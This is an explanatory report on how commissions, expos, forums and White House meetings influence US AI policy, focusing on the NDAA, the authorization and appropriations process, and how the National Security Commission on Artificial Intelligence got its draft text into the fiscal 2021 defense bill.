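# How industry and national security gatherings shape US AI policy

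## The meetings, and where US AI policy gets written

US policy on artificial intelligence (AI) consists of the laws, orders, rules and promises that govern how the government buys and uses AI, what companies may sell or invest in, and where public money for AI goes. The officials who write it depend on private companies for much of what they know, because those companies build nearly all of the leading systems. Technology executives, defense officials and members of Congress therefore meet often, on commissions, at expos and think-tank events, at invitation-only forums, and occasionally at the White House. Some of what they say at these meetings later becomes policy.

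People disagree about whether that is a problem. Some think the industry is steering the rules in its own favor, some see ordinary expert advice, and others think the government mostly uses the companies for its own ends. Judging between these views is hard without knowing what kinds of meetings exist and which documents are binding.

### What a convening is

A convening is an organized gathering, public or closed, where executives, officials and lawmakers discuss a policy subject. Convenings are easy to confuse with Washington's older and better-documented channels of influence.

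In a congressional hearing, a committee picks the witnesses and its members question them on the public record. At an industry or national security gathering, an executive and a senator may sit on the same panel or eat at the same dinner, which the executive may have paid for.

Registered lobbying is paid contact with officials on behalf of a client. Under the Lobbying Disclosure Act of 1995, a person who makes more than one such contact and spends at least a fifth of their working time for that client on lobbying counts as a lobbyist, and their firm or employer must file quarterly reports on the issues and the money. The act exempts publicly available speeches, testimony to a committee, and advice given as a member of a formal federal advisory committee. If a chief executive asks for the same thing on an expo stage and in a senator's office, only the office visit could count toward a lobbying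 report. Few chief executives spend a fifth of their time lobbying, so the report would seldom list them as lobbyists, but a registered company that lobbies on its own behalf must include its employees' lobbying costs in its reported total.

The Federal Election Commission publishes campaign donations to candidates. Conference sponsorship money goes to the organizer instead.

Groups often influence policy without a gathering. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Letter to Congress on the Fiscal Year 2027 National Defense Authorization Act* (2026) went directly to the four lawmakers who lead the Armed Services Committees, two from each party. The Project On Government Oversight (POGO), a watchdog group, also sent Congress a list of requests for the bill. Because groups may have requested the same provision by letter in the same month as a gathering, any claim that the gathering produced it has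 to account for those letters.

Convenings themselves come in five main kinds.

| Kind | Who calls it | Who pays | Who may attend | What it produces |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Statutory commission, such as the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence (NSCAI) | Congress, by passing a law | Taxpayers | Appointed members, staff and invited witnesses; the public at open sessions | A report with recommendations, sometimes with draft bill text |
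| Standing advisory committee, such as the Pentagon's Defense Science Board | An agency head or Congress | The agency | Appointed members; the public at open sessions | Advice to the agency |
| Expo or think-tank event, such as the AI+ Expo | A nonprofit, think tank or trade group | Sponsors, donors and exhibitors | Usually anyone who registers | Speeches, product displays, contacts |
| Invitation-only forum, such as the Hill and Valley Forum | Private organizers, often with lawmakers taking part | The organizers and their backers | Guests on a list | Talks, some of them public, and acquaintance |
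| Closed-door meeting, such as a White House session with chief executives | A president, an agency or a congressional leader | The host's office | Whomever the host invites | Often nothing on paper, sometimes a signed text |

These categories overlap a little in practice. An expo can have a private dinner attached, and an invitation-only forum can stream its main stage. Commissions and advisory committees also have legal duties that private events don't, since the Federal Advisory Committee Act of 1972 (FACA) opens many of their meetings and records to the public. The last column probably matters most for tracing influence, because a commission's report contains specific recommendations that anyone can compare with the text of a later bill, while an expo leaves a program and some videos.

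### The documents that count as policy

Most federal AI policy appears in five kinds of documents: executive orders, agency rules, voluntary commitments, appropriations acts, and the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA), Congress's annual defense policy bill.

An executive order is a written instruction from the president to federal agencies. It needs no vote, and the next president can revoke it. On September 29, 2026, President Trump signed one directing the government to replace "AI" with "Super Intelligence" in official usage. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that Trump also called on Congress to write the new term into law, which an executive order can't do by itself. An agency rule is a binding regulation that a department writes under powers granted by statute, normally after publishing a draft and taking comments.

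One policy can pass through several of these forms, as the limits on American investment in Chinese technology did, according to *Latest NDAA Supports AI Safety, Innovation, and China Decoupling* (Kraus, 2026). President Biden ordered the limits in 2023 under a statute that gives presidents emergency economic powers. The Treasury Department then wrote rules that forbid some investments and require notice of others, with thresholds based on how much computing went into training an AI system. In December 2025 Congress included the Comprehensive Outbound Investment National Security (COINS) Act in the NDAA, which gave Treasury clear authority of its own to run and revise the program and meant that a new president could no longer end it just by signing an order.

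In September 2026, six AI companies signed an accord at the White House. It is a voluntary commitment, a promise to the government with no legal penalty for breaking it. The accord covers internal controls, audits and board oversight, according to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026).

### Why AI provisions end up in the defense bill

Most bills in Congress die without a floor vote, but the NDAA reliably becomes law. *Defense Primer* (2025), from Congress's research arm, the Congressional Research Service, counts fiscal 2025 as the 64th consecutive year with an enacted NDAA. The fiscal 2026 act made it 65. The House and Senate Armed Services Committees each draft a version. Each chamber debates and amends its own, negotiators settle on a single text, both chambers vote on that text, and the president signs it. Someone with a paragraph to insert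 can try to get it into the committee draft, a floor amendment, or the final negotiated text.

People in Washington call such a bill "must-pass", and that status changes how members vote on its provisions. In December 2024 the House speaker added a clause that barred the military's health program from paying for gender-affirming care for service members' children. Twenty-one Democratic senators tried to strike the clause and failed (Fung 2024, *List of Democrats who voted for defense act*). The Senate then passed the bill 85 to 14, with only 10 of its 47 Democrats voting no, because the bill also included a pay raise for junior troops and $3 billion for military housing. The clause might well have lost a separate vote, but it became law because few members were willing to defeat the whole bill.

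The National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA) can include provisions unrelated to the military. The fiscal 2026 bill includes survivor benefits for the families of firefighters who die of job-related cancers, according to Ripon Advance's *Several Nunn-backed provisions secured in final NDAA* (2025).

A stand-alone AI bill is harder to pass. In June 2026, House members of both parties proposed a general AI framework that would let federal law override state AI laws for three years (Kelley, 2026, *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years*). Such a proposal needs its own floor time and its own majority in each chamber, and opponents can vote against it without harming the troops.

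Congress usually passes the NDAA, which is why it is called "must-pass," but the fiscal 2027 bill ran into trouble. In July 2026 a Senate vote stopped that chamber's version from moving forward, according to CBS News' *Senate Democrats block must-pass defense policy bill over Iran war objections*. A week later the House passed its own version by 216 to 212. House leaders also arranged to attach an unrelated and bitterly contested voting bill before sending it to the Senate, Lee (2026) reports in *House Passes $1.15 Trillion Defense Spending Bill*. The NDAA's must-pass status attracts such riders, which can make the bill harder to pass. In mid-October Cooper and Burke (2026), in *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate*, were still comparing the text passed by the full House with one approved only by a Senate committee. AI was still a headline item in both chambers' proposals, according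 to The Star's *China competition looms large in 2027 US defence bill* (2026).

The fiscal 2026 NDAA, which became law in December 2025, has 37 AI-related sections, according to AGORA, a database of AI laws and policies kept by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). CSET also finds that most of the AI provisions Congress has passed are in NDAAs. Kraus similarly says that most successful federal lawmaking on AI since ChatGPT came out in late 2022 has happened in the defense bill.

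The Congressional Research Service's *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act* (2026) lists only five of those sections under the heading "Artificial Intelligence". The rest are scattered through the 1,259-page act, and they vary greatly in importance. One requires the Pentagon to remove the Chinese company DeepSeek's AI from its systems within 30 days. Another sets up a committee of senior defense officials to plan for much more advanced AI, and the committee's duties end on December 31, 2027. A third allows the secretary of defense to create AI research institutes but doesn't require it. Another creates a pilot program to spread "a data and AI culture" at embassies. A count of 37 treats all of these as equal, and it depends on who decides which sections are about AI.

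Passing a law also doesn't settle how it will be carried out. One section requires the Pentagon to build a framework for assessing its AI models, including whether they comply with ethical principles. Kraus points out that the department's AI strategy puts speed ahead of caution, and he suspects the framework may emphasize safety less than the statute's text does.

### Authorizing a program and paying for it

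The NDAA has one large limitation, which its name half reveals. It authorizes, and it does not pay.

The Congressional Research Service's *Overview of the Authorization-Appropriations Process* (2012) describes federal spending as a two-step process. Congress first passes an authorization, which creates or continues a program and permits funding for it. Congress then passes an appropriation, which supplies the money. House and Senate rules separate the two steps, while the Constitution requires an appropriation before any money can leave the Treasury (Saturno and Lynch, *The Appropriations Process*, 2023).

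The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Making appropriations for the Department of Defense* (2026), a draft bill from November 15, begins with the statement that "the following sums are appropriated, out of any money in the Treasury", and its first sum is $56,052,343,000 for Army personnel. The NDAA has no equivalent statement. The two bills are sometimes consistent. According to the committee's summary, *Defense, 2027*, the appropriations bill fully funds a 3.6 percent military pay raise, in line with the Senate's separate NDAA.

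For AI, the gap between what Congress authorizes and what it funds can be wide. The COINS Act authorizes $150 million a year for two years to run the investment program, roughly nine times the yearly amount Treasury requested in early 2024. Treasury gets that money only if an appropriations act provides it. Different committees write those acts, so people who persuade the Armed Services Committees to back an idea may still have to persuade the appropriators.

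Appropriations are often late, too. Fiscal 2027 began on October 1, 2026, and Congress still had not settled its appropriations on November 23, Beinart (2026) reported from the Senate in *Coons*. When Congress misses the deadline, it usually passes a continuing resolution, a stopgap that holds spending near last year's level and generally bars new programs. The Senate Appropriations Committee complains in its *Explanatory Statement for the Department of Defense Appropriations Bill, 2027* that the military spent all of fiscal 2025 under a continuing resolution, for the first time in its history. A newly authorized AI program can go unfunded for such a year.

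Authorizations still matter. In a second *Defense Primer* (2025), on the NDAA process, the Congressional Research Service calls the act a fairly reliable guide to what Congress will later fund. Some provisions also need very little money, such as the order to remove DeepSeek's software, which binds the Pentagon whatever the appropriators do.

### Timeline, 2018 to December 2026

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
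| August 2018 | Congress creates NSCAI in the fiscal 2019 NDAA. |
| March 2021 | NSCAI publishes its final report. |
| October 2021 | NSCAI dissolves, and the private Special Competitive Studies Project (SCSP) follows it. |
| 2023 | The Hill and Valley Forum begins. |
| July 2023 | Seven AI companies make voluntary safety commitments at the White House. |
| August 2023 | President Biden orders limits on investment in Chinese technology. |
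| September 2023 | Senate leader Chuck Schumer opens a series of closed AI forums for senators and executives. |
| October 2023 | Biden signs a broad executive order on AI safety. |
| May 2024 | SCSP holds its first AI+ Expo in Washington. |
| January 2025 | President Trump revokes Biden's AI safety order. |
| July 2025 | The White House publishes its AI Action Plan. |
| December 2025 | Trump signs an order against state AI laws, and the fiscal 2026 NDAA becomes law. |
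| July 2026 | Senate Democrats block the fiscal 2027 NDAA, and the House narrowly passes its version. |
| September 2026 | Six AI companies sign the White House accord. |
| November 2026 | Fiscal 2027 defense appropriations remain unsettled going into December. |

### What would count as evidence

The dates in a list like that don't show that each meeting produced the policy that came after it. For example, an earlier version of the fiscal 2026 NDAA defined artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that can match people across most mental work. Kraus notes that the final text uses the term but leaves it undefined. Comparing the two versions shows that the definition was removed, but not who wanted it removed. If an executive had complained about it to a senator over dinner at a forum that year, the senator might have passed the complaint on to the negotiators. But a committee lawyer who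 never heard of the dinner might also have found the definition unworkable, a letter might have prompted the change, or the negotiators might have dropped the definition to avoid an argument. The final text would be the same in each case, so showing that a meeting changed the policy would take other evidence.

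## What a national security commission is, and how the AI commission worked

Commissions are the type of gathering whose influence on policy is easiest to trace, and the influence of the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence (NSCAI) is easier to trace than most because it supplied draft bill text. The NSCAI is also unusual because Congress ordered its advice.

### Statutory commissions and their lookalikes

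Many bodies in Washington are called commissions, and no law defines the kind that Congress creates to advise it. The Congressional Research Service's *Congressional Commissions* (2026) uses a working definition: an independent, temporary body of several members, at least some of them appointed by legislators, that Congress creates to advise or commemorate and that reports to Congress. Congress has created more than 170 of these since 1989. A few organize anniversaries, but most study a problem, write a report and close. They can't carry out their own recommendations, and Congress usually doesn't have to reply. Critics complain that legislators use them to put off hard decisions and then ignore their recommendations.

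A presidential panel looks similar, but the president picks its members and decides what it investigates. In February 2004 President Bush created one by executive order to examine the faulty intelligence about Iraq's weapons. Political scientist Jordan Tama's *Terrorism and National Security Reform* cites a press report that Bush wanted to get ahead of an issue that could hurt his reelection. Democrats complained that he had left his own White House's handling of the intelligence out of the mandate. Holland's *Commission the Truth* describes such panels as temporary shelter from political storms. That protection can fail. President Johnson appointed a commission on urban riots in 1967, and its report implied that his social programs weren't working.

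A standing advisory committee lasts for years and normally answers to an agency head. *Outside Advisers Inside Agencies* (2020) reports that political appointees rely on these committees when their civil servants resist the administration's agenda. Democratic administrations seem to use them more at agencies with relatively conservative career staff, such as the Pentagon, and Republican ones at agencies like the Environmental Protection Agency.

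Think tanks also assemble groups of former officials and executives, and some call these groups commissions. The Atlantic Council, for example, ran a Commission on Defense Innovation Adoption. Such a group chooses its own members and topic and spends private money, and the federal open-meeting rules generally don't apply to it. Its report may be as good as a congressional commission's, but Congress didn't request it. The quickest way to tell the two kinds of commission apart is to check whether a section of a public law created the body.

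### NSCAI from founding to closure

Congress created NSCAI in section 1051 of the fiscal 2019 NDAA and told it to recommend ways to advance AI for the country's security and defense needs. The assigned subjects covered nearly all of AI policy. NSCAI's *Final Report* lists competitiveness, research investment, the workforce, data standards, ethics and the risks of military use among them.

The roster NSCAI published names each member's nominator. Each position below is either one the member held while the commission existed or the earlier post that best explains the member's selection.

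| Member | Position | Nominated by |
|---|---|---|
| Eric Schmidt, chair | Schmidt Futures; former Google chief executive | Mac Thornberry (R), House Armed Services |
| Robert Work, vice chair | Former deputy secretary of defense | Jack Reed (D), Senate Armed Services |
| Safra Catz | Chief executive, Oracle | Devin Nunes (R), House Intelligence |
| Steve Chien | Jet Propulsion Laboratory | Adam Schiff (D), House Intelligence |
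| Mignon Clyburn | MLC Strategies; former federal communications commissioner | Frank Pallone (D), House Energy and Commerce |
| Chris Darby | Chief executive, In-Q-Tel, which invests for US intelligence agencies | Mark Warner (D), Senate Intelligence |
| Ken Ford | Florida Institute for Human and Machine Cognition | Senate Commerce, no legislator named |
| José-Marie Griffiths | President, Dakota State University | John Thune (R), Senate Commerce |
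| Eric Horvitz | Microsoft | Adam Smith (D), House Armed Services |
| Andy Jassy | Chief executive, Amazon Web Services | Greg Walden (R), House Energy and Commerce |
| Gilman Louie | Alsop Louie Partners, a venture capital firm | Wilbur Ross, secretary of commerce |
| William Mark | SRI International, a research institute | James Mattis, secretary of defense |
| Jason Matheny | Georgetown University | Richard Burr (R), Senate Intelligence |
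| Katharina McFarland | National Academies board on Army research; former Pentagon acquisition official | Jim Inhofe (R), Senate Armed Services |
| Andrew Moore | Google | James Mattis, secretary of defense |

The commission had 15 members, none of them serving in Congress. Six congressional committees filled two seats each, with the senior Republican and the senior Democrat apparently choosing one member apiece, and cabinet secretaries filled the other three. (Ford's entry lists only the committee, but by that pattern its senior Democrat would have nominated him.) The four legislators who led the Armed Services Committees, which write the NDAA, had chosen both the chair and the vice chair. Four members worked for Oracle, Microsoft, Amazon or Google, which all sell cloud computing, and this raised conflict-of-interest questions.

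The commission began work in the spring of 2019 and sent Congress a short initial report that July. Its interim report in November contained 27 preliminary judgments and seven principles, among them that world leadership in AI is a national security priority and that ethics and strategic necessity are compatible. The interim report set the tone but gave congressional committees little to put in a bill.

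NSCAI's final report was due in March 2021, and waiting for it would have meant missing a full year of defense and budget bills. The commissioners chose to release proposals every quarter instead, as NSCAI's *First Quarter Recommendations* (2020) explains. They timed the March 2020 batch to arrive just after the president's budget request, while Congress was working on fiscal 2021. They asked Congress to double civilian AI research funding to $2 billion, against the $973 million the administration had requested for fiscal 2020. They also wanted a steering committee on emerging technology under the second-ranking defense and intelligence officials and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, and they wanted the head of the Pentagon's AI center to report directly to the secretary of defense. Some requests were small, such as adding computational thinking to the military's entrance test.

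The batch came in seven parts, one of them a classified annex on foreign threats. Two appendices followed, with a funding table and legislative language. The commissioners also sorted their requests by funding source. Defense items had to fit within the existing defense total, while the civilian research increase needed new appropriations. A second batch in July 2020 listed 35 actions for Congress and the executive branch, and the commission released another interim report in October. NSCAI said Congress had already adopted "a number of" its recommendations in the fiscal 2021 NDAA before the final report came out.

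That report, published in March 2021, is 756 pages long. In *Letter from the Chair and Vice Chair*, Schmidt and Work warn that "America is not prepared to defend or compete in the AI era." They present AI as a contest that the United States must win against China. They ask for a Technology Competitiveness Council in the White House, an academy to train digital workers for government, about $35 billion to revive chip manufacturing, and $40 billion for AI research. They call the research money a modest down payment and expect hundreds of billions in federal spending to follow.

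A set of "Blueprints for Action" accompanied the 16 chapters, listing steps for each department and including draft bills and executive orders. NSCAI says it held five public plenary sessions, totaling about 15 hours, and posted more than 700 pages of drafts for comment, though a court had ruled in 2020 that the open-meeting law applied to it.

Most commissions would have stopped after publishing a final report, but NSCAI still had about six months left. Defense Daily's *NSCAI To Spend Next Six Months Helping Implement Recommendations From Final Report* reports that its executive director, Yll Bajraktari, said the commissioners would concentrate on getting specific proposals into the next NDAA. The commission closed in October 2021, while Congress was still working on that bill.

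### Finished text and someone to carry it

The commission's method of drafting legislative text makes sense given the work it saves congressional aides. An aide who likes the idea of a steering committee on emerging technology still has to work out who leads it, what it must do, when it reports, which existing law to amend and whether the Pentagon will object. She probably covers several other subjects and may have a few days before the committee's deadline. A commission that sends her a finished section of a bill has done most of that work. Her boss can offer it as an amendment and point to a bipartisan panel if anyone asks where it came from. Commissioners can't offer amendments themselves, so the text still needs a legislator with a vote on the right committee.

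Political scientists have a theory for this kind of help, although they developed it to explain lobbying. Hall and Deardorff (2006), in *Lobbying as Legislative Subsidy*, start from the observation that lobbyists spend most of their time with legislators who already agree with them, which is odd if they are trying to buy votes or change minds. The prices also seem too low for vote buying. One careful study they discuss found that farm groups won votes on the 1985 farm bill by raising their contributions by only $180.

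They argue instead that lobbying is a "legislative subsidy", a gift of information, political intelligence and labor to legislators who already share the group's goals. The argument rests on five assumptions: legislators must work to influence policy, their time and staff are scarce, they care about several issues at once, they care about some issues more than others, and lobbyists specialize.

To illustrate the argument with invented numbers, suppose an office has 100 hours of staff time and prefers to spend 20 on AI and 80 on other issues. If each hour produces one unit of progress, the office can choose any mix of progress on AI and other issues that adds up to 100 units. A group then donates finished AI work that would have taken the staff 10 hours, which raises the total to 110. If the office keeps the same proportions, it ends up with 22 units on AI and 88 on other issues. AI gains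 only 2 units because the staff spend most of the saved time on other issues. In an office that gives AI 60 percent of its time, AI would have gained 6 units, so groups do best by helping their strongest allies.

Hall and Deardorff think a matching grant is the better comparison, since a draft is useless until the office adds work of its own. If the group contributes one hour for every hour the office spends on AI, the line becomes *O* = 100 − *A*/2. The office's original 20 hours now yield 40 units on AI without reducing its work on anything else. The office may also be tempted to put in 30 hours, for 60 units on AI and only 70 on the rest. The legislator then gets more done on AI, and perhaps neglects a lower priority, without having changed her opinion of AI.

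Much of this theory fits NSCAI. It predicts that groups will favor committee leaders, who have more professional staff and more control over the agenda, and NSCAI got its chair and vice chair through such leaders. It also predicts that legislators will welcome experts who have no campaign money or voters to offer. If the theory is right, a commission's influence would appear as extra AI provisions from members who already cared about AI, rather than as changed votes. Those members would also leave other work undone, which is nearly impossible to observe.

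The theory fits NSCAI less well in other respects. In the theory, a lobbyist serves a group with its own objective and chooses whom to help. Congress paid for NSCAI, set its subjects and picked most of its members, so the arrangement looks more like hiring temporary staff than receiving a gift. NSCAI also published its proposals, including to people who might use them to prepare a rebuttal. Its leaders, Schmidt and Work, also wanted to change minds, and they write of "a duty to convince" the country's leaders. Hall and Deardorff allow for persuasion, but they consider it the less common kind of lobbying.

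Another objection to the theory, or at least to taking comfort from it, comes from the legal scholar Lawrence Lessig. Marginal Revolution's *A model of political corruption* (2011) quotes Matthew Yglesias's summary of Lessig's answer to Hall and Deardorff: because not every cause can afford to supply this help, legislators drift toward the parts of their agenda that moneyed interests share, and policy shifts in their favor without anyone taking a bribe. A publicly funded commission could correct for that by drafting bills that no company would pay for. NSCAI did some of this, such as in its proposals on ethics training and on documenting how AI systems work. But four of its members came from companies that could easily have paid for their own drafting, so it is hard to say how much the public money offset this advantage.

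### Why some commissions get results

Finished text doesn't guarantee a law, and the usual view in Washington is that commission reports are ignored. Tama (2011), in *The Impact of National Security Commissions*, tested that view on all 51 commissions that reported on national security between 1981 and 2006. He expected commissions to have more impact if they followed a crisis, were created by the executive branch, or had a narrow mandate. He compared this with two alternatives, that impact depends on expertise and that commissions rarely cause any change.

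A panel of scholars described and criticized Tama's study of commissions' impact in *Roundtable, Volume III, No. 16* (Holsti, Dahl and colleagues, 2012). Tama measured impact in two ways. He checked whether the government adopted a commission's main recommendations, at least in part, within two years. He also interviewed 209 people, mostly commissioners, staff and officials, and had them rate a commission's effect on policy from 1 to 5. The median score was 2.95. The commission on the September 11 attacks scored highest, at 4.61, and a 1992 commission on women in the armed forces scored lowest, at 1.33.

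His three expectations largely held up. Political credibility mattered more than technical knowledge, and commissions also did better when their reports were unanimous and when they lobbied for their proposals afterward. In *Three Cheers for Blue-Ribbon Panels* (The Wilson Quarterly, 2011), he writes that commissions created by Congress have a weaker record partly because legislators take so long to set them up and appoint members that the moment for reform may pass. A later article, *Crises, Commissions, and Reform*, adds that a commission can give people who already want change one proposal to rally around.

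The Hart-Rudman Commission is Tama's best example. In January 2001 it warned of a direct attack on American soil and proposed a new homeland security agency, but almost no one paid attention. After September 11, senators took up the proposal again, and the law creating the Department of Homeland Security was enacted in November 2002. A congressional aide told Tama that the department would not have been created without the commission.

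Holsti and colleagues admired the study but found weak points. Loch Johnson considered the interview scores debatable and noted that Congress created the top scorer, the September 11 commission, and gave it a broad mandate, the opposite of what two of the three expectations would suggest. Erik Dahl pointed out that the standard for success was low. The panel that followed the 1998 embassy bombings counts as a success because embassy security got more money, although the panel did not change how Americans saw the terrorist threat. Glenn Hastedt asked where the ideas came from. The September 11 commission gets credit for the post of director of national intelligence, an idea that goes back at least to 1971. The same question matters for NSCAI, because a provision can match its draft text and still have originated in a Pentagon office.

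The political scientist Amy Zegart (2007) found a much gloomier record. She tracked the 340 recommendations for reforming US intelligence in a dozen unclassified studies from 1991 to 2001. The agencies and Congress did nothing about 268 of them, or 79 percent. They fully carried out 35, most of which were suggestions to study the problem more. Her sample mixes blue-ribbon commissions with the government's own reviews and think-tank task forces, so her figures don't describe commissions alone.

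The two results conflict less than they seem to. Zegart counted every recommendation, while Tama looked at the main ones. Most commissions of the 1990s were also not prompted by a major crisis, and Tama would expect little from those. The results also depend heavily on when the counting stops. The proposal for a homeland security department, made in January 2001, would count as a failure if the count ended on September 11 and as a success under a two-year test.

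Judging by Tama's findings, NSCAI started with poor odds because no attack or scandal prompted it, Congress created it, and its mandate was enormous. In its favor, the members agreed on the final report and spent months promoting it. It may also have needed less of a crisis than the commissions in his data, because adding a small provision to a bill that passes every year is easier than founding a department. Tama's measure of adoption focuses on main recommendations, so it would miss many of these small wins.

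### Two commissions that seated members of Congress

Unlike NSCAI, two similar commissions have seats for serving legislators. The defense bill that created NSCAI also created the Cyberspace Solarium Commission, where four of the 14 seats went to serving legislators, including both co-chairs, Senator Angus King and Representative Mike Gallagher. Four more went to federal departments and agencies. The National Security Commission on Emerging Biotechnology, which Congress created in the fiscal 2022 NDAA, has two senators and two representatives, and Senator Todd Young chairs it. Eric Schmidt, who served on NSCAI, is also a member of the biotechnology commission.

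A commissioner who is also a serving legislator can introduce the commission's recommendations as bills. The biotechnology commission published its final report in April 2025, and within days its congressional members introduced a bill to create the White House coordination office it recommended. NSCAI had to persuade a legislator outside the commission to introduce each of its proposals.

Tama's work suggests, however, that having sitting members of Congress on a commission can make it harder to reach agreement. Twelve of the 18 people on the 2010 fiscal commission were members of Congress, subject to their usual party pressures, and only 11 of the 18 approved the final proposals. He argues in The Wilson Quarterly that respected former members would have been a better choice. The cyber and biotechnology commissions probably faced less of this risk, because legislators were a minority on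 both and neither had to propose tax increases or benefit cuts.

| Commission | Serving legislators | Reported results | Who counted |
|---|---|---|---|
| NSCAI | None of 15 | About 20 percent of recommendations carried out by December 2024 | Unclear |
| Cyberspace Solarium | 4 of 14 | 75 percent of the original recommendations carried out by August 2021 | The commission itself |
| Emerging Biotechnology | 4, including the chair | About half of the recommendations introduced as bills by September 2025; more than a dozen enacted that December | Apparently people close to the commission |

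Solarium, which had four legislators as members, reported a success rate of 75 percent about 17 months after its main report, while NSCAI's is about 20 percent after 45 months. The gap suggests that seating legislators helps a lot, but it may overstate the benefit, because Solarium graded itself, on a list of about 80 recommendations in a single field. One important success was the post of national cyber director. But even with its legislators, Solarium could not get Congress to act on its proposal for a cybersecurity committee in each chamber, which would have taken power from existing committees.

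Solarium's leaders continued the project at a think tank, the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, where they still publish yearly progress reports on their own recommendations. Tama found this kind of follow-up useful, but it also means that the main people tracking how many recommendations are adopted want the number to be high. The biotechnology figures are even harder to compare with the others. An introduced bill hasn't changed anything yet, and any of the "more than a dozen" provisions could be a large research program or a request for another report.

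## When a commission's recommendation counts as having become law

The Batch's *U.S. AI Strategy In Gear* (2021), a newsletter item summarizing a Wired article, gives two counts of NSCAI's success in Congress that differ by a factor of ten. Tara Rigler, a former spokesperson for the commission, told the newsletter that lawmakers had put 19 of its recommendations into the fiscal 2021 NDAA. The item also reports that the commission's recommendations had gone into "over 190 laws" in 2021 alone.

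The 190 can't be a count of laws, because Congress didn't pass that many. The National Archives' *117th Congress*, a list of the laws from that session, has 81 entries, and only 52 of them date from before November, when the newsletter came out. Several rename courthouses or post offices, and one concerns dog training for wounded veterans. Adding the fiscal 2021 NDAA, which became law on January 1, 2021, two days before the session began, brings the total to only 82. The 190 may have started as a count of bills or separate provisions, or as a typo for 19.

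The figure of 19 is believable but doesn't mean much by itself. Leishman (2021), in *National Security Commission on AI to Disband in October; Robert Work Quoted*, gives it as the commission's own count, worded as "over 19". Rigler's examples include testing recruits for computational thinking, training personnel staff to hire AI specialists, and funding non-defense AI research. An NDAA can authorize that research spending but can't provide the money, so at least one of the 19 recommendations was unfinished when it became law.

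The Cyberspace Solarium Commission's success rate depends heavily on what is counted. In January 2021 the commission (2021) announced that 27 provisions of the new NDAA drew on 25 of its recommendations. The Foundation for Defense of Democracies, or FDD (2020), had just put this at 25 of the commission's 52 legislative recommendations, or 48 percent. But in August 2021, according to Government Technology, the commission reported that the government had adopted 22 percent of its 82 recommendations, or 18, and was on track with another 57 percent. The count had apparently fallen from 25 to 18, presumably because the commission now counted a recommendation only once agencies had acted on it.

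Solarium's reported success rate of 75 percent dates from that same month, so it must include many recommendations that were only on track. The share it had finished was close to the 20 percent reported for NSCAI, but Solarium got there in less than half the time. FDD also gives a benchmark of about 31 percent full adoption for commissions that were not prompted by a disaster. NSCAI's figure is lower, but the two counts probably don't define adoption the same way.

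### Degrees of adoption

A recommendation counts as adopted here if it is enacted or carried out in a form traceable to the body that made it. Comparing a commission's proposal with the eventual law gives four possible results.

| Degree | What the comparison shows | NSCAI example |
|---|---|---|
| Text copied | The law repeats the commission's wording, including details that another drafter would be unlikely to choose | Guidance on hiring AI specialists |
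| Same measure, changed terms | The law creates what the commission proposed but changes who runs it, how long it lasts or whether it is compulsory | Pentagon steering committee on emerging technology |
| Same aim only | The law pursues the commission's goal by other means | Digital service academy |
| Not enacted | No law does either | White House technology council |

Whether a measure was funded and carried out matters at least as much as the degree of adoption. Congress can copy a commission's text exactly and then never fund the program.

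The other is whether the idea had an earlier or independent source. Rigler told The Batch that the State Department formed a cyberspace bureau in January 2021 in response to NSCAI's concerns. But in June 2019, a month before NSCAI submitted its first short report, the department had already notified Congress of its plan for such a bureau. NSCAI may well have sped up the plan, but it can't have been the source of the idea.

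### The paper trail from 2020

The clearest case of copying is a section on hiring, which appears in full in ETO AGORA's *FY2021 NDAA, Division A, Title XVII, Section 1751* (ETO is the Emerging Technology Observatory, the CSET project that runs the AGORA database). In March 2020 NSCAI proposed that the secretary of defense issue guidance within 180 days so that "organizational leaders assume greater responsibility for the results of civilian hiring". The law has the same deadline and phrase. It also has the same instruction to prefer panels of experts over personnel staff when judging applicants, and it likewise encourages looking at portfolios of their past work. Both texts cite volume 451 of Department of Defense Instruction 1400.25 for referral bonuses.

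That reference is better evidence of copying than the shared subject, because a match suggests copying only to the extent that it would be surprising without it. The strength of the evidence can be measured by dividing the chance of the match if Congress worked from NSCAI's draft by the chance of the match if Congress never saw it. Suppose two independent drafters would cite the same volume of the same instruction at the same point in the same list one time in a thousand. The ratio would then be close to 1,000. Both texts are also meant to get the Pentagon to hire more AI experts, but that was likely either way, so the ratio for that match is close to 1 and it is almost no evidence of copying.

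NSCAI didn't get everything it wanted, even where Congress copied its draft. The draft would have let the heads of the military departments waive civil-service qualification standards that kept expert panels from choosing the best applicant. Congress cut this provision, probably the strongest in the proposal. It also replaced the duty to issue guidance with a duty to review existing guidance and issue new guidance "where beneficial". A progress report is due to Congress one year after the new guidance comes out, so if the Pentagon decided its existing guidance was fine, it would arguably never have to report.

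The same draft also influenced other parts of the bill. The House version, printed in the Congressional Record (2020) that July, has six consecutive sections on a steering committee, AI training for personnel staff, unclassified workspaces for people awaiting security clearances, electronic portfolios, self-directed AI training, and part-time jobs for professors. NSCAI's draft covers the same six topics in the same order, with other proposals in between. If two drafters had chosen these topics independently and ordered them at random, the orders would match one time in 720.

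The House Armed Services Committee's (2020) log of amendments for its drafting session lists two that came from NSCAI, so there is no need to rely on odds here. James Langevin, the Democrat who chaired the subcommittee on emerging threats, offered one listed as "NSCAI Recommendations for NDAA". Elise Stefanik, the subcommittee's senior Republican, offered another "package of recommendations" from NSCAI. Stefanik had introduced the 2018 bill to create the commission, so she was already an ally, as Hall and Deardorff's theory of lobbying as a subsidy to allies would predict. In March 2021, Schmidt, Work and colleagues (2021), in *Joint Written Testimony*, presented the final report to a joint hearing of two House subcommittees, one of which had Langevin and Stefanik as its senior members.

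A search of the log for NSCAI's name would miss at least one related amendment. Jackie Speier, another Democrat, offered an amendment on "Measuring and Incentivizing Programming Proficiency", the title of one of NSCAI's draft sections, but her entry doesn't mention the commission. The committee put all three amendments into one package with dozens of others, on subjects as unrelated as botulinum vaccines and supercavitating ammunition. Members decided on the package as a whole, so we can learn little from the result about what most of them thought of NSCAI's ideas.

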